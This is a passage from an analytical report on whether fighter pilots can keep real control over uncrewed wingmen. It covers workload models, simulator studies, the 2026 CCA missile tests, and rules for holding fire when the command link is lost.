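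The same calculation can be worked backwards from six wingmen. If each interaction took 15 seconds, each wingman would have to work unattended for more than seven minutes at a time, but two fighters approaching head-on cover the last 80 km in two and a half minutes. If each wingman instead needed attention every minute, the pilot would have about two seconds for each, which is enough to press a button but not to check an identification.

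So a pilot probably can't lead six wingmen through a fight while judging every shot on its merits before approving it. Leading six might be possible if the pilot set their tasks and limits beforehand, the kind of prior control that van Diggelen and colleagues describe. Alternatively, AI could fly the pilot's own aircraft, as DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme intends. Flying takes up half of the pilot's capacity, and this would free part of it.

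An air force could also raise the fan-out by giving up control. The formula measures how well the vehicles perform, and a wingman that chooses and attacks its own targets can perform well with little input from the pilot. A manufacturer that advertises a high fan-out should therefore have to say which decisions the pilot was still making.

### Neglect time is partly a matter of trust

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tried to measure neglect time in advance by putting simulated robots in random places, giving them random goals and timing how long each one worked before it reached its goal or got stuck. Their measurements consistently overestimated how long people would leave the robots alone. Operators anticipated problems and stepped in early, or gave a robot short, easy goals because they didn't trust it with longer ones. Some also kept watching a robot that was working well.

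To account for this, *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) splits neglect time into how long the robot can actually manage alone and how long the human thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and the fan-out a person achieves falls further below that limit as the two times diverge. In the study's test, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out.

How well a pilot's trust is calibrated therefore affects how many wingmen the pilot can command. If a wingman can manage alone for 60 seconds but the pilot checks it every 30, the fan-out drops from 5 to 3. A pilot who leaves each wingman for 90 seconds appears able to command seven, but each one then performs below the standard for 30 seconds in every cycle.

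Pilots in the US programme appear to have moved away from constant checking. Cantwell (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*, reports from an Air Force panel that pilots first asked for as much information and detailed control as possible, but asked for less as they gained confidence through repetition, especially in virtual environments. According to the panel, this reduced the burden on them. The pilots may have learned what they could safely ignore, or they may have become complacent. Giving them a wingman that occasionally makes mistakes would show which explanation is right.

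### Four aircraft and a 30-second veto

Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula with a simulator in which one person supervised four uncrewed aircraft attacking air defences on the ground. The aircraft took off with routes and targets already assigned. The operator had to watch their progress, replan when something unexpected happened and answer questions from a commander.

There were four versions of the display:

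1. A table of times and targets, with a column for the next expected action.
2. A coloured timeline for each aircraft.
3. The same timeline, with warnings about busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them.
4. The timeline, with software that armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

Twelve people took part, three with each version. Nine were military officers or officer cadets, and nine had some experience as pilots. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13.

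Most of the waiting time (63 percent in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one) occurred because people failed to notice that an aircraft needed attention. Some left an aircraft circling because they had forgotten to fire, and others let one fly into a danger area. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times from the harder session into their formula, predicted capacity fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display.

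The fall was 36 percent even for operators who had only a veto, which would reduce a fan-out of five to about three. Automating the firing didn't solve the problem, because operators could still overlook an aircraft that needed a new plan. The waiting times also may not reflect the mistake that matters most for human control, which is failing to notice and veto a bad shot. The aircraft then fires on schedule, without waiting for the operator.

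The third display was meant to protect operators from overload, but in the harder session they unexpectedly became absorbed in trying to perfect the schedule. Fixing one conflict sometimes created another, and meanwhile they lost track of the aircraft. A fighter display that suggests ways to reduce the pilot's workload could distract the pilot in the same way, so it should probably make few suggestions and none during an attack.

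The percentages are very rough because only three people used each display. Cummings and Mitchell always used four aircraft, so the falls of 36 and 67 percent are in what the formula predicts, and they did not test whether an operator's performance would collapse with a fifth. The targets were on the ground, and the operators did not have to fly an aircraft themselves. Both differences suggest that a fighter pilot would do worse.

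In a 2002 US Air Force Research Laboratory study, Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and the laboratory's Mark Draper had 12 people control one, two or four simulated aircraft by hand, by approving the software's proposals, or by letting the software act unless they vetoed it. Approval had some clear performance advantages over both other methods. This is encouraging for human control because it suggests that removing the approval step doesn't necessarily make a team more effective. But the study was small and used at most four aircraft, and a veto might work better in a faster fight.

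The laboratory's researchers later developed IMPACT, a system in which one person calls plays for a mix of uncrewed vehicles defending a base. Its first evaluation had seven participants.

### What the flight trials measured

The most relevant flight trial took place at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Aerospace America (2026) reports that an F-15E and an F-16 worked with two XQ-58s, jet-powered uncrewed aircraft about the size of a CCA, in a two-against-two scenario beyond visual range. The main aim was to learn about pilots' workload and situation awareness when they manage autonomous teammates as well as their own aircraft. The squadron had started with basic navigation and safety checks, then moved on to one-against-one intercepts before this trial.

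Major Trent McMullen, an F-15 pilot who works on the tests, said the team came away with recommendations for the cockpit, including how best to display the autonomy's planned actions and current state. He also said the agents had to request permission before each simulated shot, so the trial included the kind of interruption that would take up a pilot's time in combat. But the published account contains no workload scores, error rates or response times.

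It also leaves out who commanded the XQ-58s. This matters because an F-15E carries a second crew member, who operates the sensors and weapons, while most F-16s have only a pilot. A workload that a two-person crew handles easily could be too much for one person.

In a separate demonstration, an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 Avenger, an uncrewed jet made by General Atomics, from a tablet in the cockpit. The F-22 has one seat, so this is closer to what most pilots with wingmen would face. Cantwell reports that the Air Force planned to continue such "quarterback" demonstrations in 2026, using equipment representative of what squadrons would have. A flight like this shows that the uncrewed aircraft receives and carries out the pilot's commands, but not how much of the fight the pilot missed while looking at the tablet. With only one uncrewed aircraft, it also can't show how the workload grows with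 a second or third.

In a 2024 test by Lockheed Martin and the University of Iowa, a battle manager in an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two L-29s with AI controlling their autopilots, according to EurAsian Times' *AI-Powered Aircraft Set To Transform U.S. Air Force Ops*. The L-29s worked together against two mock enemy aircraft with simulated weapons. The L-39 has two seats, so someone other than the battle manager was presumably flying it.

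| Trial | What it involved | Published evidence on workload |
|---|---|---|
| Eglin | F-15E and F-16 with two XQ-58s | Testers studied workload and produced display recommendations, but no figures are public |
| F-22 and MQ-20 | One pilot directing one aircraft by tablet | None, a demonstration of control |
| L-39 and two L-29s | Battle manager assigning targets by touchscreen | None, a demonstration of delegation |

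Iowa's laboratory recorded pilots' eye movements and workload in the L-29 for DARPA, so it has the equipment for further studies. It could fly the L-39 mission with two, three and four aircraft to command, some real and some simulated, and record how often the battle manager assigned a friendly aircraft as a target.

### Fighter pilots in the Munich simulator

The Bundeswehr University Munich has run the longest public series of studies with fighter pilots as the commanders. In these studies, the pilot of a simulated single-seat fighter has commanded as many as three uncrewed combat aircraft. The university's *MUM-T testing in the jet simulator* (2019) describes a four-week campaign with two German Air Force pilots each week. Eight pilots is a small sample, but they are much closer to the intended users than students are.

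The Munich approach is called task-based guidance. *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments* explains that the pilot gives a high-level task to an agent on board each uncrewed aircraft. The agent must interpret the task, break it into steps and carry them out. A task names an object and an action, such as "reconnoitre this site", and the agent works out the route.

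Schwerd and Schulte report that pilots in the fighter simulator had very high trust in their uncrewed teammates. The pilots chose a high level of automation when time was short and used detailed control to improve software-generated plans. This is sensible, but it means they checked the software's work least closely when they were hurried, which is also when decisions are most likely to involve a missile.

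The group has also built assistance that adapts to the crew's workload. Brand and Schulte describe an associate for cockpit crews that works more like a cautious human co-pilot than like ordinary automation, which handles one function and can't catch a mistake about the mission as a whole. The associate infers what the crew are doing, estimates their workload and leaves them alone for as long as it can. When they miss something urgent, it first draws their attention to it. If they can't cope, it simplifies the task, and it takes the task over only as a last resort.

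That order of intervention would suit a fighter with wingmen, provided that the associate was never allowed to approve shots. If it took over whatever the pilot couldn't handle, it would start approving shots when the pilot was most overloaded, and the wingmen would become autonomous weapons halfway through a fight without anyone having decided that they should. The associate could still safely take over fuel checks, formation changes and routine messages.

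An adaptive system also has to measure the pilot's state correctly. In *Fighter Cockpit Adaption to Online Situation Awareness Measurement*, Schwerd and Schulte (2022) use eye tracking to estimate what a pilot is aware of, and alert the pilot to relevant information that he or she seems to have missed. They worked out what a fighter pilot needs to know by analysing the job with eight pilots. Their method addresses the main cause of waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. However, a pilot can look at a symbol without understanding it, so the tracker can detect what the pilot has not looked at more reliably than what the pilot has misunderstood.

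Bundeswehr University Munich's *Publikationen* lists several newer studies. In 2025, Karl Tschurtschenthaler and Axel Schulte presented an experimental evaluation of software that recognises what a pilot is doing and when the pilot switches tasks. Sissy Friedrich and Schulte presented work towards analysing situation awareness and moral judgement in missions with armed uncrewed aircraft. This work is the most relevant to human control, because a pilot might manage three wingmen efficiently and still make worse decisions about whether to shoot.

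### Commanding by task

A pilot who commands by flight path has to draw a route and change it whenever the enemy moves. Commanding by task shortens each interaction and lengthens the neglect time, which is how long an aircraft can be left alone. Both changes increase the fan-out, the number of aircraft one pilot can control. A single pilot probably could not direct several aircraft in a fight without commanding by task.

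The drawback is that the pilot has to know how the wingman will interpret the task. "Attack the western formation" does not specify what the wingman should do if the formation splits, or whether it may cross in front of a friendly fighter to reach its target. Planners would have to define such commands beforehand, and pilots would have to practise using them.

A pilot can save more time by giving one task to several wingmen. In *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation*, Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte (2021) had German Air Force pilots try ways of delegating to several uncrewed vehicles. A pilot can give each vehicle its own task or give one task to a team that divides the work. If a pilot commands wingmen in pairs, the fan-out of five becomes five pairs, or ten aircraft.

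A group order works only for tasks that the wingmen can share. If the pilot has to judge each shot separately, the pilot still has to make two decisions for two wingmen with two targets. With a group order, a pilot who misidentifies a formation also sends two aircraft after it instead of one.

The Munich pilots wanted to move between broad tasks and detailed control, and Penney likewise argues that people must be able to adjust their level of control as the battle changes. But each additional level gives the pilot more to keep track of. A pilot with three wingmen at three levels of autonomy could easily be wrong about which mode one of them was in, as the Patriot director was in 2003. It would therefore be safer to keep all of them under the same rule for weapons, even if their freedom to manoeuvre differs.

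### Voice, touch, gaze and stick

In a Munich doctoral thesis on directing uncrewed aircraft from a fighter cockpit, *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit*, Dudek (2025) compared four ways of giving them tasks. Pilots could press items on a touchscreen, draw gestures on it, speak, or look at an object and press a button. Four simulator studies with German Air Force pilots supported the overall concept. How well each method worked depended heavily on the situation, and none was best in all of them. Dudek recommends letting the pilot choose.

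A touchscreen shows exactly what the pilot has selected, but it needs a free hand and a look inside the cockpit, and it is awkward to use in a hard turn. Voice commands leave the hands and eyes free but compete with the radio, and software may mishear a pilot who is straining against 7 g. Looking at an object and pressing a button on the stick or throttle is quick and lets the pilot keep hold of the controls, but the eye tracker has to pick the right symbol when two may be almost touching. Giving the pilot all three methods adds equipment to fit and procedures to learn.

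How a pilot enters commands may matter less than its prominence in demonstrations suggests. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing one, remembering what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and giving the command. They found that giving the command was a minor part when there were several robots. Suppose that in the earlier example, these parts take four, four, five and two of the 15 seconds, respectively. Halving the time for the command raises the fan-out from 5 to 5.3, while halving the time for the first two parts raises it to about 6.5. A display that helps the pilot find the right wingman and recall what it was doing would therefore help more than a faster way to give commands.

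Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025), in *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, note that demonstrations with CCA prototypes currently use handheld tablets. Tablets may not be a good long-term solution, partly because a 14-inch screen can show only a limited amount of live data, and too much data can overload pilots or make them less alert. Hayhurst and colleagues suggest brain-computer interfaces as one way around this, but those would speed up the exchange of information without giving the pilot more time to think about it.

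Penney (2022), in *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations*, recommends building the controls for wingmen fully into the fighter's own software. The pilot could then see the wingmen's tracks and the fighter's on one display instead of comparing two pictures that don't quite match. Integration takes longer, however. McMullen said the hardest part of the Eglin work had been fitting the autonomy to older hardware, data links and requirements not written for it. A tablet avoids some of that trouble, which makes it useful for tests but also makes it tempting to keep using one afterward.

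### Showing what the wingman intends to do

A pilot who can see a wingman's next move can check it without asking and has a chance to object before the wingman acts. Smith and Schnell's L-29 results suggest that helping pilots divide their attention can also lower their workload.

Showing more information about each wingman clutters the pilot's display, and the clutter grows with the number of aircraft. If the display shows a planned route, a target, a confidence level and a list of alternatives for each of three wingmen, the pilot has a dozen more things to look at. A less cluttered design would show the target and the time to the next request for every wingman, and the rest only for the wingman the pilot has selected.

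Usually, the software proposes a plan and the pilot accepts or changes it. Dudek tested an alternative called critiquing, in which the pilot makes the assignment first and the software then points out possible problems and suggests other solutions. Critiquing could help pilots notice the system's errors, but the interactions took longer than with proposals.

Suppose that accepting a proposal takes 10 seconds and critiquing one takes 15. With a neglect time of 60 seconds, the fan-out is 7 with proposals and 5 with critiquing. A pilot who critiques would command two fewer wingmen but be more likely to notice a mistake.

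Dudek recommends choosing between them case by case. Routes, fuel and sensor positions seem suitable for proposals, because mistakes there are usually recoverable. Target assignments better justify the extra five seconds, at least before the fight begins.

### Giving the command to somebody else

If one pilot has too much to do, an air force can add a second crew member. Penney recalls that the F-4's designers added a second cockpit because they feared that flying the fighter, working its powerful radar and firing its missiles would overload one pilot. When the Air Force replaced the F-4 with the F-15, it wanted a single pilot again, and better displays and computers made that possible. Commanding wingmen again raises the question of whether one pilot can handle the work, and nobody can yet show that better displays will be enough this time.

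A second crew member in the same aircraft can focus on commanding the wingmen while the pilot flies. The two can talk without a radio that an enemy might jam, and both know what is happening to their own aircraft. By the earlier calculation, a crew member who doesn't have to fly could spend up to 70 percent of their time on wingmen and direct three of them instead of one. The drawbacks are a larger or shorter-ranged fighter, another person to train, and another life at risk. This isn't an option for the F-22 or the F-35, which have only one seat.

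Command could move to another aircraft instead, as in the L-39 trial. Airbus has also guided five target drones from a command-and-control aircraft. A commander further back has more room, a bigger display and no incoming missiles to evade, so they may have the attention to question an identification. But they depend on data links for everything they know about the fight, so if the wingman's sensors make a mistake, the commander's display may repeat it.

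A commander on the ground has the most space, faces the least danger and can share the work with others, but depends on the longest data link. If a message takes two seconds each way and the wingman is 19 seconds from firing, the commander has 15 seconds to respond, or none if the enemy jams the link.

Command of a wingman could also pass from one crew to another during a mission. Penney quotes Tim Grayson, then an adviser to the Air Force Secretary, who imagined one crew launching a wingman and another taking it over later in the fight. A pilot under attack could then hand the wingmen to someone with attention to spare. The new commander would first have to learn what each wingman was doing and which targets the previous commander had ruled out. Olsen and Wood count that kind of reorientation as part of every switch between robots, and it would surely take longer for a commander who had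 not seen the earlier part of the fight.

A handover also has to leave exactly one person with weapon release authority. Otherwise, one person may approve a shot that the other has just refused, or the wingman's request may go unanswered because each thinks the other has the authority. Under a simple rule, the old commander would keep the authority until the new one has accepted it and repeated back the current targets, and the wingman would hold its fire until then. That might take ten seconds or more, so crews would need to make the handover before the enemy is within 50 km or wait until the engagement is over.

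## An uncrewed fighter fires a missile: the CCA tests of 2026

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme is the US Air Force's plan to buy uncrewed wingmen in large numbers. In 2026, the Air Force ordered the first two types into production, an F-22 pilot directed one of them in flight, and each type fired its first missile. In a press release, the Air Force again promised that a human would decide on every weapon release, and a general said the aircraft could carry out the firing sequence autonomously.

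### Two aircraft, with the software bought separately

General Atomics builds the FQ-42 Vengeance (prototype YFQ-42A) and Anduril builds the FQ-44 Fury (prototype YFQ-44A), both jets with no cockpit. Vengeance can carry missiles in an internal bay, which keeps its radar signature small, while Fury carries them under its wings (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*).

The Air Force awarded production contracts for both in June 2026, four months early. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gives a goal of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. By October, the service was aiming for 500 by 2032, according to Stassis (2026) in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*.

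Each wingman should cost about a third as much as an F-35A, or about $28 million, based on the average F-35A price of around $83 million reported in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026). At that price, an air force could afford a few losses caused by wingmen holding their fire while waiting for a human. Testing has already destroyed at least one, a YFQ-42A that crashed in the California desert in the spring. The type didn't fly for about a month afterward.

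The Air Force buys the software in two layers. Flight autonomy handles take-off, landing and following a set path, while mission autonomy carries out the tasks the pilot assigns (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*). Officials call the second layer "software sold separately" because the Air Force chooses its supplier independently of the aircraft's manufacturer.

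Every vendor has to comply with a government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), so the Air Force should be able to load one company's mission software onto another company's aircraft. In February, software from Collins Aerospace flew a YFQ-42A for more than four hours while a person on the ground gave it commands. Shield AI was preparing to fly its own software on the YFQ-44A.

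Six companies can now sell mission autonomy to the programme for six years. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI won funding for the first of two six-month contests, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027.

Someone also has to write the software that stops the aircraft from firing until a human orders it to. If it is part of the mission autonomy, each vendor will write its own version, and an update could change it. The Air Force could instead require every vendor's commands to pass through separate software, as they did through the Johns Hopkins framework on the X-62A. It could then test that software thoroughly and leave it unchanged while vendors changed their tactics. The contract announcement doesn't specify which approach the Air Force has chosen. Two aircraft and three funded vendors make six combinations, and a successful shot with one is weak evidence about the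 other five.

The payment scheme could also affect human control. The Air Force will pay a vendor's full licence fee only if the software meets its operators' needs, judged partly by their feedback. This is a sensible way to avoid paying for unusable software, but a busy pilot may give the best marks to software that rarely interrupts. The Air Force would have to measure how well the software helps pilots catch a bad shot, since they may not know when they have failed to catch one.

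### Flying with crewed fighters

The Air Force practised with a substitute, the MQ-20, before it tried a real CCA. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to control an MQ-20 over a data link called BANSHEE, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit*. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) reports that a later flight added patrols and simulated attacks on threats.

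In April 2026, operational airmen ran a series of YFQ-44A flights from start to finish, in place of the usual engineers and test pilots. In the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who is responsible for buying the aircraft, argues that an "85% solution" today is far better than a perfect one that never arrives. That attitude is reasonable for refuelling procedures or route planning, but it would be terrible for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones.

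By September, the YFQ-44A had flown alongside F-35s, but *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) described a true teaming demonstration as still to come. In early October, an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A high-level directives, and its onboard software determined how to carry them out. The directives included "simulated combat tasks", according to Stassis, whose account doesn't describe the tasks or identify the mission software.

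The October flight had a fighter pilot in command but no real missile. The main accounts of the two missile shots don't mention a crewed fighter directing either one. The Air Force therefore still has to show a pilot flying a fighter while judging a wingman's shot with a real missile. Both types are due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026.

### The YFQ-44A's shot in July

The missile was an AIM-120, the standard American radar-guided missile for fights beyond visual range. The Air Force announced the shot on 15 July. It probably took place on 10 July, since the identifier of the launch photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft* begins with 260710.

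Mark Shushnar, who runs Anduril's autonomous aircraft business, gave the clearest account of the sequence, which appears in Trevithick (2026), *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*:

1. The aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California.
2. Anduril's Lattice software "ingested a target track", meaning that it received data on where a target was and where it was going.
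3. An operator ordered the aircraft to engage that target.
4. The aircraft fired the missile.

General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the missile "was tracking the target". He declined to give more details.

The target existed only in software. An AIM-120 normally flies towards positions that the launching aircraft sends it, then switches on its own radar to find the target. A digital target doesn't reflect radar, so the missile presumably followed positions supplied by a computer. If so, the test didn't cover the last part of the flight, when a missile searches for the target on its own and may find the wrong aircraft. According to Hawley, this is how a Patriot interceptor hit the F/A-18 in 2003.

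Press reports differ on whether the missile was live. Breaking Defense and New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* both described a live munition. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) calls the event a live-fire test without describing the missile's contents. But an Air Force spokesperson told Stassis that it was an inert AIM-120. This is the most specific official statement, and it fits the others if "live-fire" means that a real missile left the aircraft under its own power. "Inert" would then mean that the missile had no explosive warhead, which it didn't need because the test had no target.

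Reports also differ on how much the software did. New Atlas credits it with locating the target, locking on and working out an intercept course. Shushnar says only that Lattice received a track. Someone on the ground could have sent the aircraft the invented target's position, so the software may not have had to find or identify it. Either way, nobody had to work out whether a real radar contact was friendly.

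An "operator" gave the order. New Atlas reports that the operator was on the ground, which is plausible, but the U.S. Air Force's release doesn't confirm it. The Air Force does expect people to command some of these aircraft from the ground. In Ohio in August, it had five companies demonstrate portable command posts for the programme.

Anduril calls the shot a "beyond-line-of-sight strike", which may indicate how the operator's order reached the aircraft. Over flat ground, an aircraft at 10,000 metres can stay in direct radio contact out to about 410 km, where the curve of the Earth blocks the signal. Edwards is in the Mojave Desert, so distance alone would probably not have broken direct contact. The operator may have deliberately used a satellite or another relay, or Anduril may only mean that the simulated target was far from the aircraft. The release mentions a data link between the aircraft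 and the weapon, which is separate from the link that carried the operator's order.

The test is good evidence that the aircraft can carry a missile, receive an order and fire safely. It provides much less evidence about human judgement. The target was assigned and the launch was the purpose of the test, so the operator had no reason to refuse, and one who was paying no attention would have produced the same result.

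### The YFQ-42A's shot in November

General Atomics' aircraft fired its first AIM-120 in November over the China Lake range, also in the Mojave Desert. The missile left from the internal bay, which the company considers an important stealth advantage. Stassis (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that the target was again digital.

The preparation had followed the same steps as for the YFQ-44A. The aircraft first carried inert missiles so that testers could check its handling. Testers then checked the link between aircraft and missile and made sure that the aircraft carried out "operator commands" precisely. Neither Rogoway's account nor Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* identifies who ordered the November shot, where that person was or what link carried the order.

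An aircraft with its missile under the wing can launch almost at once, while one with an internal bay must first open the doors. If opening them takes a second or two, the operator has slightly longer to cancel the shot, provided the software accepts a cancellation after the doors have started to move. Testers could measure the latest moment at which a cancel order works, and a pilot's display should count down to that moment rather than to the launch.

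### Shots at real targets in Australia and Turkey

Australia and Turkey had already fired missiles from uncrewed fighters at real target drones in December 2025. An Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat, built by Boeing, hit a jet-powered Phoenix drone with an AIM-120. A Turkish Kizilelma fired two of Turkey's own Gökdoğan missiles, at least one of them at a target drone.

In the Australian test, the crew of an E-7A, a large radar aircraft, authorised the shot. According to Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera*, the E-7A had custody of the MQ-28, which flew with crewed Super Hornet fighters. The MQ-28 received the target through the E-7A and adjusted its position before the E-7A's crew authorised it to engage.

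This arrangement spares a busy fighter pilot the decision. It may also provide evidence that doesn't depend on the wingman's sensors, because the E-7A has its own powerful radar. But if the wingman relied entirely on the E-7A's track, a mistake on board the E-7A would have led to a mistaken shot without anyone checking it.

Air Marshal Stephen Chappell of the Royal Australian Air Force said that command authorities were passed for the MQ-28 to "deploy, engage, and fire". This could mean that a person approved one shot at one drone, or that a person let the aircraft decide the timing, and perhaps more. Boeing and the Australian government haven't released the control scheme, the data links or the sensor information used just before launch, so outsiders can't tell which happened. Boeing's claim that an "autonomous aircraft" completed the engagement doesn't resolve this, because an aircraft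 can fly autonomously and still wait for permission to shoot.

The human's part in the Turkish shot is even less clear. Trevithick describes the missiles and the target but not who approved the launch. Hitting a real drone is better evidence of a working weapon than either American test provides, but it doesn't show how the decision was divided between human and machine. Until we know the Turkish control arrangements, the Australian case is more useful for comparing who was in charge.

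### Two statements in one press release

In its July release, the U.S. Air Force says that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons". It says that only a human operator decides whether to release any weapon, and that the operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times".

A few lines later, General Dale White, who oversees major weapons programmes for the Pentagon, seems at first to contradict the promise. He says these tests show the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

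The two statements are compatible if a human decides to attack a particular target and the aircraft then flies to a firing position, prepares the missile and launches it. Ordinary fighters already run the launch sequence automatically once the pilot gives the command. A CCA would also automate the flying and some of the timing. This division of tasks seems to be what happened in July, and it is probably what White meant.

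But his words also fit much wider orders, because almost anything can be a parameter. A pilot could specify one aircraft, or a block of airspace and a ten-minute window.

| What the pilot specifies | What the aircraft still decides | Does a human decide on each release? |
|---|---|---|
| This aircraft, one missile, now | How to carry out the launch | Yes |
| This aircraft, one missile, once it is in range | Where and when to fire | Yes, as long as the pilot can still cancel |
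| These four aircraft, up to four missiles | Which to attack first, when to fire and how many missiles to use | Only by approving all the missiles together |
| Any hostile aircraft in this area for the next ten minutes | Everything from identification onwards | No |

The first statement rules out the last row. It also seems to rule out the third, because the decision to release "any" weapon most naturally means each weapon. US policy is looser, since it allows a pilot to assign a whole formation without the wingman counting as an autonomous weapon. If the Air Force intends to use formation orders, it is really promising that a human will select the targets, and saying so would be clearer.

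The second row is the most likely to cause trouble in practice. Suppose a pilot orders a shot when the target is 60 km away and the wingman fires at 40 km. At the closing speed of 530 m/s used earlier, the order is 38 seconds old when the missile leaves. Although the pilot decided on this release, a friendly aircraft may since have crossed in front of the target, or a controller may have corrected the identification.

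Several conditions would make the fire order more than a formality. The order should apply to one track, and lapse if the wingman loses that track or can no longer tell it from another. It should expire after a set time unless the pilot renews it. The software should immediately tell the pilot about any new evidence that the target might be friendly, and hold its fire until the pilot answers. A pilot who learns something over the radio should be able to cancel the order with one action.

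The pilot also needs a real chance to stop a shot. As with Centaur, testers could measure this by inserting bad shots into simulated missions, including some at targets revealed as friendly only after the order. This would be inexpensive with digital targets and would test the promise better than the launches in July and November did.

### When the link fails

The Air Force can't guarantee that an operator will have command and control "at all times". A radio link may fail because the wingman has banked and its body is blocking the path between the two antennas, because a mountain is in the way, or because an enemy is jamming it. The link may also fail in only one direction, so a pilot could see that the wingman is about to attack the wrong aircraft but have no way to tell it to stop.

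The wingman first has to detect that it has lost contact. It can do this by starting a timer when a regular signal from the pilot stops. A longer timer would avoid disarming the wingman whenever the link drops briefly, but would leave it armed for longer with nobody in charge.

Suppose, for illustration, that gaps in the link last two seconds on average and that their lengths follow an exponential distribution, with short gaps common and long ones rare. About one gap in 150 would last longer than ten seconds. Over a mission with 30 gaps, a ten-second timer would have about an 18 percent chance of disarming the wingman unnecessarily at least once. If hard manoeuvring raised the average gap to five seconds, about one in seven would last longer than ten seconds. In ten seconds, the distance between the wingman and its target would shrink by 5.3 km.

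Once the timer has run out, designers have several options.

**Holding fire** is the simplest way to keep the promise. The wingman could still fly, watch with its sensors, jam the enemy's radar or act as a decoy. But an enemy could then disarm it by jamming the link, and the pilot may have been counting on its missiles.

If the command link fails, the wingman could follow a planned route home, which would keep it from wandering through a battle. But a silent aircraft heading for a friendly base resembles the Tornado that the Patriot battery shot down in 2003. Air defence crews would have to know the route, and the wingman's IFF equipment would have to work independently of the command link.

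It usually makes more sense to try to regain contact before going home. In simple conditions, the strength of the pilot's signal relative to the jamming depends on

(distance from jammer to wingman / distance from pilot to wingman)²,

multiplied by the ratio of the two transmitters' power. If the wingman halves its distance to the pilot and stays equally far from the jammer, the pilot's signal becomes four times stronger relative to the jamming. A wingman that flies back towards its leader may therefore be able to ask for new orders within a minute or so. Directional antennas and signals that hop between frequencies can help as well.

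The wingman could **continue under earlier authority** and complete an attack that the pilot has already ordered on a particular aircraft. Suppose the pilot gives the order at a range of 60 km, the link fails at 55 km and the wingman fires at 40 km. The wingman would have flown without supervision for 28 seconds before firing.

There is a reasonable argument for allowing this. People accept that a pilot may not be able to recall a missile during the 32 seconds or so it takes to fly 40 km, so it seems odd to forbid 28 unsupervised seconds before launch. But before launch, the wingman can still keep its missile. Continuing also adds the two periods together, so the pilot's last chance to intervene comes a minute before the missile arrives.

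This option is defensible only for a target that the pilot chose individually, and only for a short time. The wingman must also still be able to reliably identify the aircraft it is following as the one the pilot chose.

A wingman that detects an incoming missile can defend itself without firing a weapon by turning away, releasing decoys or jamming the missile's radar. Shooting back is the harder case. The self-defence exemption in US policy doesn't cover a wingman with no supervisor, and the July promise doesn't include an exception for self-defence. If the Air Force keeps that promise, the wingman can't shoot back, even if it will be shot down as a result.

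It's unclear which combination the Air Force has chosen, because the July release and the contract announcement don't describe what the aircraft does after losing its link. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Shield AI advertises that its software lets aircraft respond to unexpected conditions and complete missions "without human intervention", but this general claim doesn't establish that a CCA may fire by itself. The promise implies that a disconnected wingman holds its fire, though this is less certain for targets that a human has already approved.

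The Air Force has a good reason to keep the exact rules secret. If an enemy knew that the wingmen returned to base after ten seconds without a link, it would jam them just long enough to send them back. But the Air Force could publish the limit on weapons without revealing the timer or the route. It could state that a CCA never fires without a link, or that it may complete an individually approved attack within a classified time limit. Either statement would make the promise much easier to judge.

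### Whether jamming makes autonomous firing inevitable

The best-known argument for letting wingmen fire on their own is that wingmen that need permission to shoot depend on a radio link, which any capable enemy will try to jam. Without the link, they will be useless in the war the Air Force is buying them for. An enemy whose wingmen can fire without permission will have an advantage, so every air force will eventually drop the requirement. The new American targeting doctrine contains a similar idea.

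Even without jamming, a commander might want a stealthy wingman to stay silent. Every radio signal can reveal an aircraft's position, so a wingman that repeatedly transmits requests for permission loses some of its stealth.

The reply to the argument from jamming is that a disconnected wingman needs a lot of autonomy to navigate, avoid threats and find its leader again, but that doesn't mean it needs authority to attack. Losing the link also makes it worse at choosing targets, because it no longer receives tracks from other aircraft or news that a ceasefire has begun or a friendly flight has changed its route. Letting it attack when jammed would therefore give it more freedom to shoot when it has less information about who is around it.

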